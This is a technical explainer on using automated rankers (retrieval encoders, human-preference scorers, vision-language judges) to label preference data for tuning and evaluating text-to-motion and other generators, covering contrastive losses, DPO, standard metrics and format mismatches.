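# Automated Annotators for Preference Data in Generative Model Evaluation

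## What it means to label preference data with a model

Preference data record which of several outputs from a generative model is better. Developers use them to tune and compare generators. They can collect the data by asking people, or they can use an automated annotator, a model whose scores replace the human judgements. Developers of image, audio and motion generators all use automated annotators. The main case here is text-to-motion generation, in which a model turns a sentence into a sequence of body poses. *Text-driven Motion Generation* (Sahili, Neji and Tabia, 2025) describes many such generators as learning a probability distribution over motions given a text, so one sentence can yield a different motion each time the generator samples from it.

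Suppose a generator produces four candidate motions, A to D, for the prompt "a person walks forward, then sits". In A, the figure walks forward and sits down smoothly. In B, it does the same, but its feet slide over the floor. In C, it sits first and then walks. In D, it walks but never sits.

A human annotator watches the four clips and ranks them. In *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* (Voas, Huang and colleagues, 2023), raters scored two qualities separately from 0 to 4: naturalness (whether the motion looks like a real person moving) and faithfulness (whether it does what the text describes). In *Generating Diverse and Natural 3D Human Motions From Text* (Guo, 2022), crowd workers ranked motions on both at once. With either method, a careful viewer would probably rank the four clips A, B, C, D. That ranking contains six preference pairs, each with the prompt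 and two outputs, one marked winner and the other loser.

A model in the same role, a ranker, computes one number per candidate for how well the motion matches the sentence, and sorts by it. With invented but plausible scores:

| Candidate | Motion | Human order | Similarity to prompt | Model order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | walks, then sits | 1 | 0.78 | 2 |
| B | walks with sliding feet, then sits | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
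| C | sits, then walks | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| D | walks, never sits | 4 | 0.42 | 4 |

The two annotators agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on A against B. How much that matters depends on which pairs the developer keeps. For part of an audio generator's data, *Tango 2* (Majumder, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) made four sound clips per caption, chose the clip with the highest similarity as the winner, and paired it with each of the other three. Under that rule, B beats A, C and D, so one of the three pairs, B over A, contradicts the human viewer.

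### Where the similarity scores come from

Rankers for motion are usually retrieval models, which find the motion in a collection that best fits a given sentence. Petrovich, Black and Varol (2023), in *TMR*, built one from two encoders, a network for text and a network for motion. Each turns its input into a vector of 256 numbers, the embedding. Both kinds of embedding lie in the same space, so one can measure how close a sentence is to a motion. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

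$$\cos(t,m)=\frac{t\cdot m}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

Here $t$ is the text embedding, $m$ is the motion embedding, $t\cdot m$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. In two dimensions, a text at (3, 4) and a motion at (4, 3) have similarity 24/25 = 0.96. The same text and a motion at (5, 0) have similarity 15/25 = 0.6. Similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors, not their lengths.

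The directions acquire their meaning through contrastive training. One step takes a batch of $N$ texts with their matching motions and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every text $i$ and every motion $j$. It then adjusts both encoders so that the similarities of true matches rise and those of mismatches fall. The loss that Petrovich and colleagues use for this, InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\left(\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

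The first fraction compares the right motion for text $i$ with all motions in the batch, and the second compares the right text for motion $i$ with all texts. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fractions. In a batch of two pairs, if the true match has a similarity of 0.8 and the mismatch 0.5, the fraction is 0.95 at $\tau=0.1$, the value in TMR, and 0.57 at $\tau=1$. The triplet loss, an older alternative, falls to zero once the true match's similarity exceeds that of the closest wrong match by a fixed margin. *HUMAN-TCI* (2026), a recent retrieval model, includes both losses and keeps InfoNCE because it performed better.

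Some descriptions and motions treated as mismatches in a training batch actually fit each other. In one motion dataset, one annotator described a clip as a counterclockwise turn and another described it as a quarter circle walked to the left. Plain contrastive training would push such descriptions away from motions that fit them, so Petrovich and colleagues drop a mismatched pair from the loss when its description is too similar to the motion's own caption.

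A more serious limit is that training rarely shows a retrieval model the right action done badly. The wrong answers in a batch are motions that belong to other captions, such as a kick, a jump or a turn. All of them come from motion capture of real people, whose feet do not slide like B's. The model can therefore rank B above A without failing at anything it learned to do. Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *EasyTune* that general-purpose retrieval models may capture motion preferences poorly.

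### From preference pairs to a training loss

People do not agree perfectly about which output is better. When Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators compare generated images, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. The standard description of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, is therefore probabilistic. It gives every output $x$ for a prompt $c$ a hidden score $r(x,c)$, the reward, and sets the chance that $x_w$ beats $x_l$ to

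$$P(x_w\succ x_l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every reward for one prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

The older way to use preference pairs has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the generator's outputs score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for language models, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The goal is

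$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the generator in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the generator's own outputs. The reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. The distribution that solves this problem is

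$$p^*(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big)$$

The tuned model's probability for an output is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Tuning therefore only shifts probability among outputs the reference model can already produce, and an output with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward.

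The four candidates show the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives each of them 25% and the rewards are the similarities in the table. With $\beta=1$, the optimal distribution is nearly uniform, with 28% for B, 27% for A, 25% for C and 19% for D. With $\beta=0.1$, the shares are 48%, 35%, 16% and 1% in the same order, and with $\beta=0.01$, B gets 95%. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the reward can move the generator from the reference model. In this example, a small $\beta$ produces a generator whose figures usually slide their feet, because B's similarity is 0.03 higher than A's.

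To get from the optimum to a loss, Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output and too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the trainable generator in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss:

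$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,x_w,x_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $c$ the prompt, $x_w$ the winner and $x_l$ the loser. Each logarithm measures how much more likely the generator now makes an output than the reference model does. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.22 at $\beta=1$ but only to 0.63 at $\beta=0.1$, so a small $\beta$ leaves much more loss to remove by changing the probabilities further. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, giving the most weight to pairs the generator currently orders wrongly.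 Diffusion models, which include many motion generators, cannot compute these probabilities exactly and need an approximation.

When a ranker supplies the labels, this loss uses only which output won, not the similarities, so B's win over A by 0.03 counts as much as its win over D by 0.39. A ranker also returns the same order every time, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the weaker output sometimes wins. If a pair's label never flips, the loss keeps falling however large the implied reward gap grows. This does the most harm to near-ties, because training widens the gap just as strongly when the ranker barely separated the two outputs.

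### R-Precision, multimodal distance and FID

Text-and-motion encoders were first used in this field for evaluation. Guo contrastively trained a pair of these evaluation encoders to compute benchmark scores and proposed two metrics based on their embeddings.

R-Precision measures how often the encoder retrieves the right text. For each generated motion, one pools its own description with 31 random descriptions from the test set and ranks all 32 by Euclidean distance to the motion's embedding. The top-$k$ score is the share of motions whose own description lands among the nearest $k$, for $k$ = 1, 2 or 3. Chance gives about 3% at top-1. Real captured motions reach 51% at top-1 and 80% at top-3 on HumanML3D, a dataset of 14,616 motions with written descriptions, so the encoder misses the exact match for real data about half the time. (Petrovich and colleagues noticed that Guo's published code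 searches the other way, from text to motion.)

Multimodal distance is the average Euclidean distance between the embedding of each generated motion and the embedding of its description. Lower is better, and real motions on HumanML3D score 2.97.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, comes from image generation, where Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. It leaves the text aside and compares two clouds of embeddings, one from real data and one from generated outputs:

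$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the centres of the real and generated clouds, the covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe their spread, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value is better. All three metrics remain standard. For example, *Back to Raw Motion* (2026), which presents a new motion generator, reports all three.

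FID cannot order candidates A to D, because a single motion has no spread. Setting $\Sigma_g$ to zero for a single output reduces the formula to the squared distance between that output and the average real motion, plus a constant. The candidate nearest that average would then rank first for every prompt, even one for a cartwheel. FID needs many samples even to evaluate a whole generator, so Voas and colleagues report no per-sample results for it.

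A better FID does not imply better individual outputs. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) find that images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 score higher on ImageReward as the model takes more sampling steps, while its FID gets worse. They trace two thirds of the increase in FID to a single direction in the embedding space, along which the images drift away from the cluttered scenes of the reference photographs and towards simple compositions with one subject.

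The encoder behind a motion FID can rank individual motions against a prompt, because it comes with a matching text encoder. Sorting the candidates by their distance from the prompt gives the ranking, and multimodal distance is the average of these distances. R-Precision is less useful for ranking, since each candidate scores only 0 or 1 and all four candidates may well score 1. Ranking images against a prompt requires a different model from the Inception network behind the original FID, which is an image classifier with no text encoder.

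### Two uses for the labels, and why people automate them

Preference labels can be used to train a generator, through DPO or a reward model, or to benchmark generators and metrics. *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* (2025) uses human labels to test how closely its benchmark's automatic metrics match human judgement. For each prompt, five generators each produce a motion, and annotators compare all ten pairs.

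Labelling errors affect training data and benchmarks differently. Random errors in training data partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but systematic ones, such as a consistent failure to penalise sliding feet, do not. In a benchmark, the label defines the correct answer, so if a ranker had wrongly labelled B as better than A, a metric that correctly scored B lower would be marked wrong.

Automated annotation is appealing mostly because it saves money and time. Xu and colleagues needed two months of annotation to collect 136,892 image pairs. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, put the cost of Pick-a-Pic v2, a human-labelled set of about 850,000 image pairs, at nearly $50,000, and estimate that models can label a set of similar size for about $200. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of labelling with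 models, because Karthik and colleagues used five existing scoring models, several of which, including PickScore and ImageReward, had learned from human choices that somebody had already paid for.

Human preference datasets also become outdated. Pick-a-Pic v2 contains images 512 pixels wide, while most newer generators produce images 1,024 pixels wide. Cheap model labels let developers build a new dataset for each generation of models, but a ranker trained on old data becomes outdated too. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that HPSv3, a reward model trained on human comparisons of images from mostly older generators, gives high scores to some poor or off-topic pictures and underrates some of the best new ones. Image developers can still address this by buying new human votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained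 on about 5 million human vote pairs covering more than 100 generators. No human preference dataset for motion is that large. *MoDiPO* (Pappa, Collorone and colleagues, 2024), which first applied DPO to text-to-motion generation, found no existing dataset of motion preferences and used retrieval models to label one.

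## Choosing the model that does the ranking

Most rankers were first built for other tasks. Guo's encoders compute benchmark metrics, TMR searches a collection of motions, and PickScore predicts which of two pictures a person would choose. A developer can sort candidates by any of their scores, but the meaning of a high score depends on which mistakes the model was trained to avoid.

### Encoders trained to match

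Guo's text and motion encoders are the oldest option for motion. Their training data are pairs of a text and a motion, some matching and some not, and their loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-y)\,d^2+y\,\max(0,\,\mu-d)^2$$

Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, $y$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and $\mu$ is a fixed margin. The loss pulls matched embeddings together and pushes mismatched ones apart until their distance reaches $\mu$. A small distance therefore means that the motion looks like recordings paired with similar sentences.

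Besides the InfoNCE loss and cosine similarity, TMR has a decoder that reconstructs the motion from either its own embedding or that of its text. *MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for a later reward model, with loss weights of 1 for reconstruction and 0.1 for the contrastive loss, in line with TMR's. Reconstruction requires timing and posture, so the motion embedding probably keeps details that matching alone would discard. Those details affect the score only if the text embedding also reflects them, and captions rarely mention whether the feet slide.

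Encoders for images, sound and music are trained with the same contrastive method. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLAP is the equivalent for sound. Several models share that name, and the one from the non-profit LAION learned from about 630,000 recordings with descriptions. CLaMP 2 handles written music and learned from 1.5 million pieces with descriptions, each in both MIDI and ABC (a plain-text notation). A developer can also use its embeddings to rank generated pieces by their similarity to real works in the desired style. But CLaMP 2 takes notes as input, not audio, so it can't detect a harsh timbre or a noisy recording.

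| Model | Ranks | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's encoders | motion | 14,616 motions with captions | Euclidean distance, lower is better |
| TMR | motion | usually the same motions | cosine similarity |
| CLIP | images | 400 million images with text | cosine similarity |
| CLAP (LAION) | sound | about 630,000 recordings with text | cosine similarity |
| CLaMP 2 | written music | 1.5 million pieces with text | cosine similarity |

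The motion encoders had by far the least data. According to Tan and colleagues, this scarcity is why contrastive training matches texts and motions only coarsely.

### Why matching is easier than ranking

Contrastive training teaches a model to distinguish the right item from unrelated ones, but a ranker has to order several attempts at the same task.

Suppose the prompt is "a person jumps forward twice", and the generator produces one clip with two jumps and one with three. An encoder that captures the number of jumps might give the clips similarities to the prompt of 0.8 and 0.6, which ranks the correct clip first. An encoder that captures only the forward jumping might give both clips 0.8, so it can't rank them.

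Now put both encoders through a training step with this text, a recording of two jumps and 31 recordings of other actions, such as boxing or sitting down. Both encoders give the right recording 0.8 and each of the others 0.2. With a temperature of 0.1, the text's share of the InfoNCE loss is the same for both:

$$-\log\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+31\,e^{2}}\approx 0.07$$

Training does not favor the counting encoder in this step. If one of the 31 wrong answers is a recording of three jumps, the loss becomes 0.19 for the counting encoder and 0.73 for the vague one, so training can correct the vague encoder.

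Batches that contain such a near miss are rare. If 30 of the 14,616 motions were near misses, a random set of 31 wrong answers would include at least one about 6% of the time. Even then, TMR's filter for similar captions might remove it, because "jumps forward twice" is very similar to "jumps forward three times". Yin, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Tri-Modal Motion Retrieval by Learning a Joint Embedding Space*, keep such pairs but use the similarity of the two captions as the target. This avoids penalizing true synonyms, but it also trains the model to treat three jumps as a fairly good answer to a request for two.

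Retrieval accuracy depends heavily on the alternatives. When choosing among 32 motions, TMR ranks the right one first for 67% of texts and Guo's encoders for 52%. When the choice is among all motions in the HumanML3D test set, Yin and colleagues report 5.7% for TMR and 1.8% for Guo's encoders. Some of these errors are harmless, because many recordings fit "a person walks forward", but TMR still reaches only 11.6% when the test also accepts motions whose captions are nearly identical to the query. A set of candidates for one prompt is more like the full test set than a random batch, because it contains many close alternatives.

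In the same tests, TMR's advantage over Guo's encoders is at the very top of the list, where a ranker has to choose between good candidates. Among 32 motions, Guo's encoders place the right one in the top ten slightly more often, 96.6% of the time against 95.4% for TMR.

CLIP has a similar weakness despite its much larger training set. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that CLIP tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words. During training, it can pick out the right picture for "a dog chasing a cat" from a set of unrelated images just by recognising a dog and a cat, so training does little to teach it which animal is doing the chasing.

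### Turning retrieval errors into preferences

If the problem is a lack of difficult wrong answers, one remedy is to go looking for them. EasyTune does this with a method called self-refining preference learning, which turns a retrieval model into a reward model without human labels. Tan and colleagues start from ReAlign, a retrieval model that can also score the half-finished, noisy motions inside a diffusion model. They then repeat four steps:

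1. Take a caption and score a batch of 32 recorded motions against it.
2. Keep the ten motions with the highest scores.
3. If the caption's own motion is not among the ten, make it the winner and the top-scoring motion the loser. If it is among them, create no pair.
4. Update both encoders so that the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

The loss in the last step is the divergence between the model's softmax probabilities for the two motions and a target of 100% for the winner. For one pair this reduces to

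$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(R(x_w,c)-R(x_l,c)\big)$$

where $R$ is the similarity multiplied by a trainable scale. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section. If the loser's score is 2 higher than the winner's, the loss is 2.13, and it falls to 0.69 when the scores are equal. Tan and colleagues took the form of the loss from Pick-a-Pic, where it fits a scorer to human choices. In EasyTune, the model's own retrieval errors replace those choices.

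Refinement raises the model's top-1 retrieval accuracy among 32 motions from 67.6% to 69.3%, and the same treatment raises TMR's from 67.2% to 68.8%. To test whether this helps a generator, EasyTune tuned the motion generator MLD once with the refined reward model and once with the original, and compared the two versions during training. The version tuned with the refined model had better top-1 R-Precision in 57% of comparisons and better FID in 67%.

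EasyTune reports a much larger gain, raising MLD's top-1 R-Precision from 0.481 to 0.581, but most of this probably does not come from the choice of ranking model. EasyTune also changes how the reward reaches the generator, by updating the generator at every denoising step. The baseline is uncertain too, because MotionRFT, from the same group, lists untuned MLD at 0.504, which cuts the relative gain from 21% to 15%.

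A larger limitation is how the method chooses pairs. It creates one only when the correct motion falls outside the top ten of 32, which happens for roughly one caption in twenty. If a recording of three jumps ranks first and the correct recording of two jumps ranks second, the method counts the retrieval as a success and creates no pair. The training pairs therefore mostly lack the near misses that a ranker most needs to learn. A stricter cutoff would catch more of them, but Tan and colleagues found that training becomes less stable when failures are frequent. With a pool of 100 dissimilar motions, about one retrieval in six failed at the same cutoff, and they report no generation results for that setting. They also warn that a weak retrieval model mines more incorrect pairs, and that its training can collapse because unlearning a motion is easier than learning one.

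The losing motions are also real recordings, so the refined model is trained on people performing the wrong action but never on a figure performing the right action badly. The method therefore doesn't directly address sliding feet. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward lacks physical grounding, but they offer some evidence that it detects unnatural movement. When they gave the model an empty text, it scored the recorded motion higher than one generated for the same prompt in 48 of 50 cases. This is encouraging, but a ranker has to order two generated motions, which is harder than telling a real motion from a generated one.

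When tuning runs too long, the generator learns to produce outputs that score well but have faults the reward doesn't measure. For a prompt in which a person stands up, lifts the right foot and sets it down, an overtuned generator produced a figure that kept lifting its foot. Tan and colleagues recommend stopping the tuning early.

### Scorers trained on human choices

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward start from pretrained image-text models and learn from people's choices between images. Their training pairs contain differences that contrastive batches lack, such as a mangled hand or a missing object in one of two images generated from the same prompt. Their scores estimate which image people would prefer, whatever their reasons.

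Zhou and colleagues list results for these models on MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs in which one image is known to be better. The figures below are percentages of correct choices, excluding ties. GPT-4o is a general vision-language model from OpenAI with no special training for this task.

| Scorer | Learned from human choices between images | Match with the prompt | Visual defects |
|---|---|---|---|
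| CLIPScore (plain CLIP similarity) | no | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| PickScore | yes | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| ImageReward | yes | 64.7 | 81.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 70.1 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 62.5 | 98.7 |

Training on human choices helps most with judging visual defects, where it adds 13 to 25 points over plain CLIP, compared with 5 to 11 points for judging how well an image matches the prompt. This would be expected if contrastive training teaches a model what an image shows but little about how well it is made. The models also differ in size and training data, so human choices may not explain all of the gap.

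MotionCritic is the closest counterpart for motion. The version that Tan and colleagues rebuilt for MotionRFT picks the preferred motion about 85% of the time on MotionCritic's own test set of human-labelled pairs. Their reward model, which adds a small trainable module for human preference to a shared text-and-motion encoder, reaches 86%. Both preference scores depend on the motion alone. Sliding feet can lower them, but a smooth cartwheel would get the same score whether the prompt asked for a cartwheel or a bow. A developer who ranks only by such a score will favour natural movement even when it doesn't match the text.

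Scorers of this kind also absorb the tastes and social biases of the people who made the choices.

### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in words. A developer can tell it what to look for, which isn't possible with an encoder. For motion, Han, Wu and colleagues, in *AToM*, used OpenAI's GPT-4V this way. They had the generator MotionGPT produce 47,100 motions for 5,276 prompts, rendered each motion as video, and gave GPT-4V every eighth frame with the prompt and a scoring rule. There were three rules, each for its own set of prompts:

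- **Integrity:** 5 if every action in the prompt appears, otherwise 0.
- **Order:** 5 if three actions appear in the right order, 4 if they appear in the wrong order, and 3, 2 or 1 if one, two or all three are missing.
- **Frequency:** 3 if the action and the number of repetitions are right, 2 if only the action is right, 1 if the action is wrong.

Pairing motions for the same prompt whose scores differed enough produced about 80,000 preference pairs. The rules target errors that retrieval models easily miss, including the miscounted jumps above, but they don't measure quality of movement. Of the four clips from the previous section, A, B and C would get full marks under the integrity rule and D would get zero. An order rule adapted to two actions would also lower C's score. Neither rule would separate A from B, where the feet slide. A brief jerk between two sampled frames would be missing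 from GPT-4V's input.

Fifty participants compared the tuned generator's motions with those of untuned MotionGPT, and the tuned generator won 84% of comparisons on integrity, 74% on order and 70% on frequency. Metrics based on Guo's encoders showed little or no improvement. Top-1 R-Precision rose from 0.193 to 0.199 on the order prompts and stayed at 0.160 on the integrity prompts, where FID got worse. Each participant judged only five pairs per category, so the exact win rates are uncertain, but the contrast suggests that Guo's encoders are poor at detecting missing or misplaced actions and so would be poor at labelling them. The user study tested the finished generator, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4V's individual labels were right.

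For video, *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) tested the labels themselves by comparing automatic judges with human preferences on pairs of five-second clips and on one-second segments of such clips. OpenAI's o3, a general model with no special training for the task, agreed with people on 70% of the segments but only 53% of the whole clips, barely better than chance. When o3 judged each segment separately and the majority verdict was used, agreement on whole clips rose to 71%. VisionReward, a video scorer trained on human preferences, was slightly better on segments, at 72%, but reached only 62% on whole clips. Newer general models probably handle longer clips better than o3, which dates from 2025.

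Presentation order also mattered. Wu and colleagues showed o3 each pair of videos twice, swapping their order the second time, and recorded a tie when the answers conflicted. This improved accuracy on segments by about ten points.

On VisionReward's scale for matching the prompt, a video generator scored 0.770 before tuning. Tuning it on o3's whole-clip labels lowered the score to 0.759, while tuning it on o3's segment labels raised it to 0.842, close to the 0.863 from human segment labels. The automatic labels covered 5.5 times as many videos as the human labels, which made up for some of their errors. In a separate test, randomly flipping 20% of the human labels reduced the score only to 0.846, while flipping 40% reduced it to 0.782.

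Segment-by-segment judging does not transfer easily to motion. Both videos in a DenseDPO pair come from the same real video with added noise, so matching segments show the same moment. In two motions sampled independently for "walks forward, then sits", the person may sit down at different times, so comparing the third second of each could mean comparing a step with a seated pose.

### Criteria for the choice

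The first criterion is sensitivity to the quality that the generator lacks. If its figures perform the right actions but slide or jitter, a scorer trained on human judgements of movement is the better choice. If they skip or miscount actions, a vision-language judge with a specific rule is more promising than TMR. TMR is reasonable when many candidates show an entirely wrong action, because it learned to tell actions apart. A simple check is to damage some good outputs in the relevant way and see whether the score falls.

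The second consideration is how closely the ranker's training data matches the data it will rank. A ranker's scores are reliable only for inputs like those it was trained on, and motion datasets differ in skeleton, frame rate and caption style. Likewise, a CLAP model trained mostly on short sound effects may score long pieces of music unreliably.

The third is independence from the final metric. R-Precision, multimodal distance and the usual motion FID are all computed with Guo's encoders, so a developer who also labels with those encoders can't treat these metrics as independent evidence. Choosing another model helps only partly. EasyTune's reward model is separate from Guo's encoders but was trained on the same captions and motions. Tuning with it raises MLD's R-Precision to 0.581, well above the 0.511 of real recordings. People wrote the captions to describe those recordings, so the tuned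 motions are unlikely to match the captions better than the recordings do. Some of the gain probably comes from biases that the two models share.

The last consideration is cost, which depends on how the ranker works as well as on its price. An encoder embeds each candidate once, and its score also has a gradient, which methods such as EasyTune need to train a generator directly on the reward. A judge needs rendered frames and a long prompt, and Zhou and colleagues consider such prompts impractical for reward-based training. Scoring eight candidates one at a time, as in AToM, takes eight calls. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 with the order swapped, and splitting each comparison into five segments brings the total to 280 calls for a single prompt.

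## Checking that the ranker fits the data

An encoder returns a score for any input of the right size, even when the score is meaningless. So before labelling thousands of pairs, a developer has to check for a dataset mismatch, which is a difference between the ranker's training data and the outputs it must rank. The three kinds of mismatch have different symptoms and fixes.

| Mismatch | What differs | Typical sign |
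|---|---|---|
| Format | skeleton, frame rate, units, order of the values in a frame | even real motions from the ranker's own dataset score badly |
| Content | actions, or the style of the captions | real motions score well on the ranker's own dataset and badly on the new one |
| Origin | the ranker learned from recordings, the candidates come from a generator | real motions score well on both, but generated ones score higher still |

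### Format

Most text-to-motion work uses HumanML3D or KIT Motion-Language (KIT-ML), an older dataset of 3,911 motions. Both store a frame as a list of numbers in a layout that Guo introduced. As *Back to Raw Motion* sets it out, a skeleton with $J$ joints needs:

- 4 values for the root, a point at the pelvis: its turning speed, its speed in two horizontal directions and its height
- $3(J-1)$ values for the positions of the other joints
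- $6(J-1)$ values for their rotations
- $3J$ values for the velocities of all joints
- 4 values that mark whether parts of the feet touch the ground

A frame with $J$ joints has $12J-1$ values. HumanML3D has 22 joints, and so 263 values per frame, at 20 frames per second. KIT-ML has 21 joints and 251 values per frame, at 12.5 frames per second.

The two layouts look alike and are easy to confuse. The 65th value is a coordinate of the last joint in HumanML3D but part of a rotation in KIT-ML. If a developer padded a KIT-ML frame with twelve zeros, an encoder built for 263 values would accept it and return a score, even though every value from the 65th on would be in the wrong place.

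A mismatched frame rate causes a subtler error, because the layout expresses speed as distance per frame. A person walking at 1.25 metres per second covers 10 centimetres per frame at 12.5 frames per second. For an encoder trained at 20 frames per second, 10 centimetres per frame corresponds to 2 metres per second, which is closer to a jog.

Normalisation can also introduce errors. Before passing values to an encoder, the code subtracts each value's training-set mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a seated figure's pelvis is 0.5 metres high, and the ranker's statistics for pelvis height are a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The correct input is −4. If the developer leaves in the generator's scaling, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2, the input is −2, which corresponds to 0.7 metres, a half-crouch, under the ranker's statistics.

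To label data for MoDiPO, Pappa and colleagues ranked HumanML3D candidates with both TMR and Guo's encoders, but they could use only Guo's for KIT-ML. Their generators, MLD and MDM, produced motions in the original KIT-ML format. TMR's version of KIT-ML used a representation like that of SMPL, a standard digital model of the human body, and its parameters did not match. They therefore had to rank KIT-ML candidates with the same encoders that compute the benchmark metrics.

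*A Cross-Dataset Study for Text-based 3D Human Motion Retrieval* (Bensabath, Petrovich and Varol, 2024) moved the KIT-ML dataset to SMPL without converting its skeletons. It used the same recordings from AMASS, a large collection of SMPL bodies fitted to the original motion-capture markers. A few recordings were missing, which left 5,766 of 6,018 motions. MoDiPO's candidates would have had to be converted, because generated motions have no markers.

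### What conversion loses

Joint positions do not fully determine rotations. If a person twists a straight arm around its own axis, the shoulder, elbow and wrist stay where they are, so software that infers rotations from positions has to assume a value for the twist. This affects generators like the one in *Absolute Coordinates Make Motion Generation Easy* (2025), which outputs only joint coordinates in global space.

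Recovering a figure's path from its speeds requires adding them up, so small errors accumulate. An error of 1 millimetre per frame in a constant direction moves the figure 20 centimetres off course after 200 frames. Changing the frame rate also loses information. At 12.5 frames per second, no format can represent shaking faster than about six cycles per second, so a ranker can't penalise a tremor that the resampling has smoothed away.

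Retargeting, which transfers a motion to a different body, can add faults. *OMG* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates motions for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and compares its system with human-motion generators whose output has been retargeted. Two versions of one generator, Kimodo, allow a rough check of retargeting's effect, because one generates human motion that needs retargeting and the other generates robot motion directly. Their retrieval accuracy is almost equal, at 26.3% and 25.6%, but jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, is 189 for the retargeted version and 81 for the direct one. The two versions may differ in other ways, but a ranker that penalises jerk would probably rate the retargeted version lower for a fault that retargeting added.

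### The 67 values that make the picture

A candidate can have the right format and still get a misleading score. Meng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Diffusion for Text-Driven Human Motion Generation*, point out that only the first 67 of the 263 values (the four root values and the joint positions) produce the final animation. The other 196 (rotations, velocities and foot contacts) are redundant, but Guo's encoders use all of them.

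To measure how damage affects the score, Meng and colleagues damaged real HumanML3D motions and scored them with Guo's encoders. The undamaged motions have a top-1 R-Precision of 0.511.

| Change to the recordings | Top-1 R-Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|
| noise added to the 67 visible values | 0.442 | 2.0 |
| noise added to the 196 redundant values | 0.310 | 21.0 |
| visible values replaced with noise | 0.264 | 15.2 |
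| redundant values replaced with noise | 0.154 | 38.2 |

In the last row the animation is still perfect, but retrieval accuracy has fallen by more than two thirds. This is partly because there are three times as many redundant values to disturb, but the problem for a ranker is the same either way. In a recording, all 263 values agree because they come from one skeleton. A generator predicts them separately, so it can mark a foot as planted while the foot slides, or output a good motion with poor velocities. The ranker can then give quite different scores to two candidates that look identical.

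Meng and colleagues trained a new evaluator on the 67 visible values alone. Papers often call it the MARDM evaluator, after the generator introduced with it. Meng and colleagues expected it to help diffusion models, whose errors vary more from value to value than those of generators that choose from a fixed set of motion codes. It helped modestly, narrowing the FID gap between MDM, a diffusion model, and T2M-GPT, which uses codes, from 0.37 to 0.18. T2M-GPT still scored better on both FID and R-Precision.

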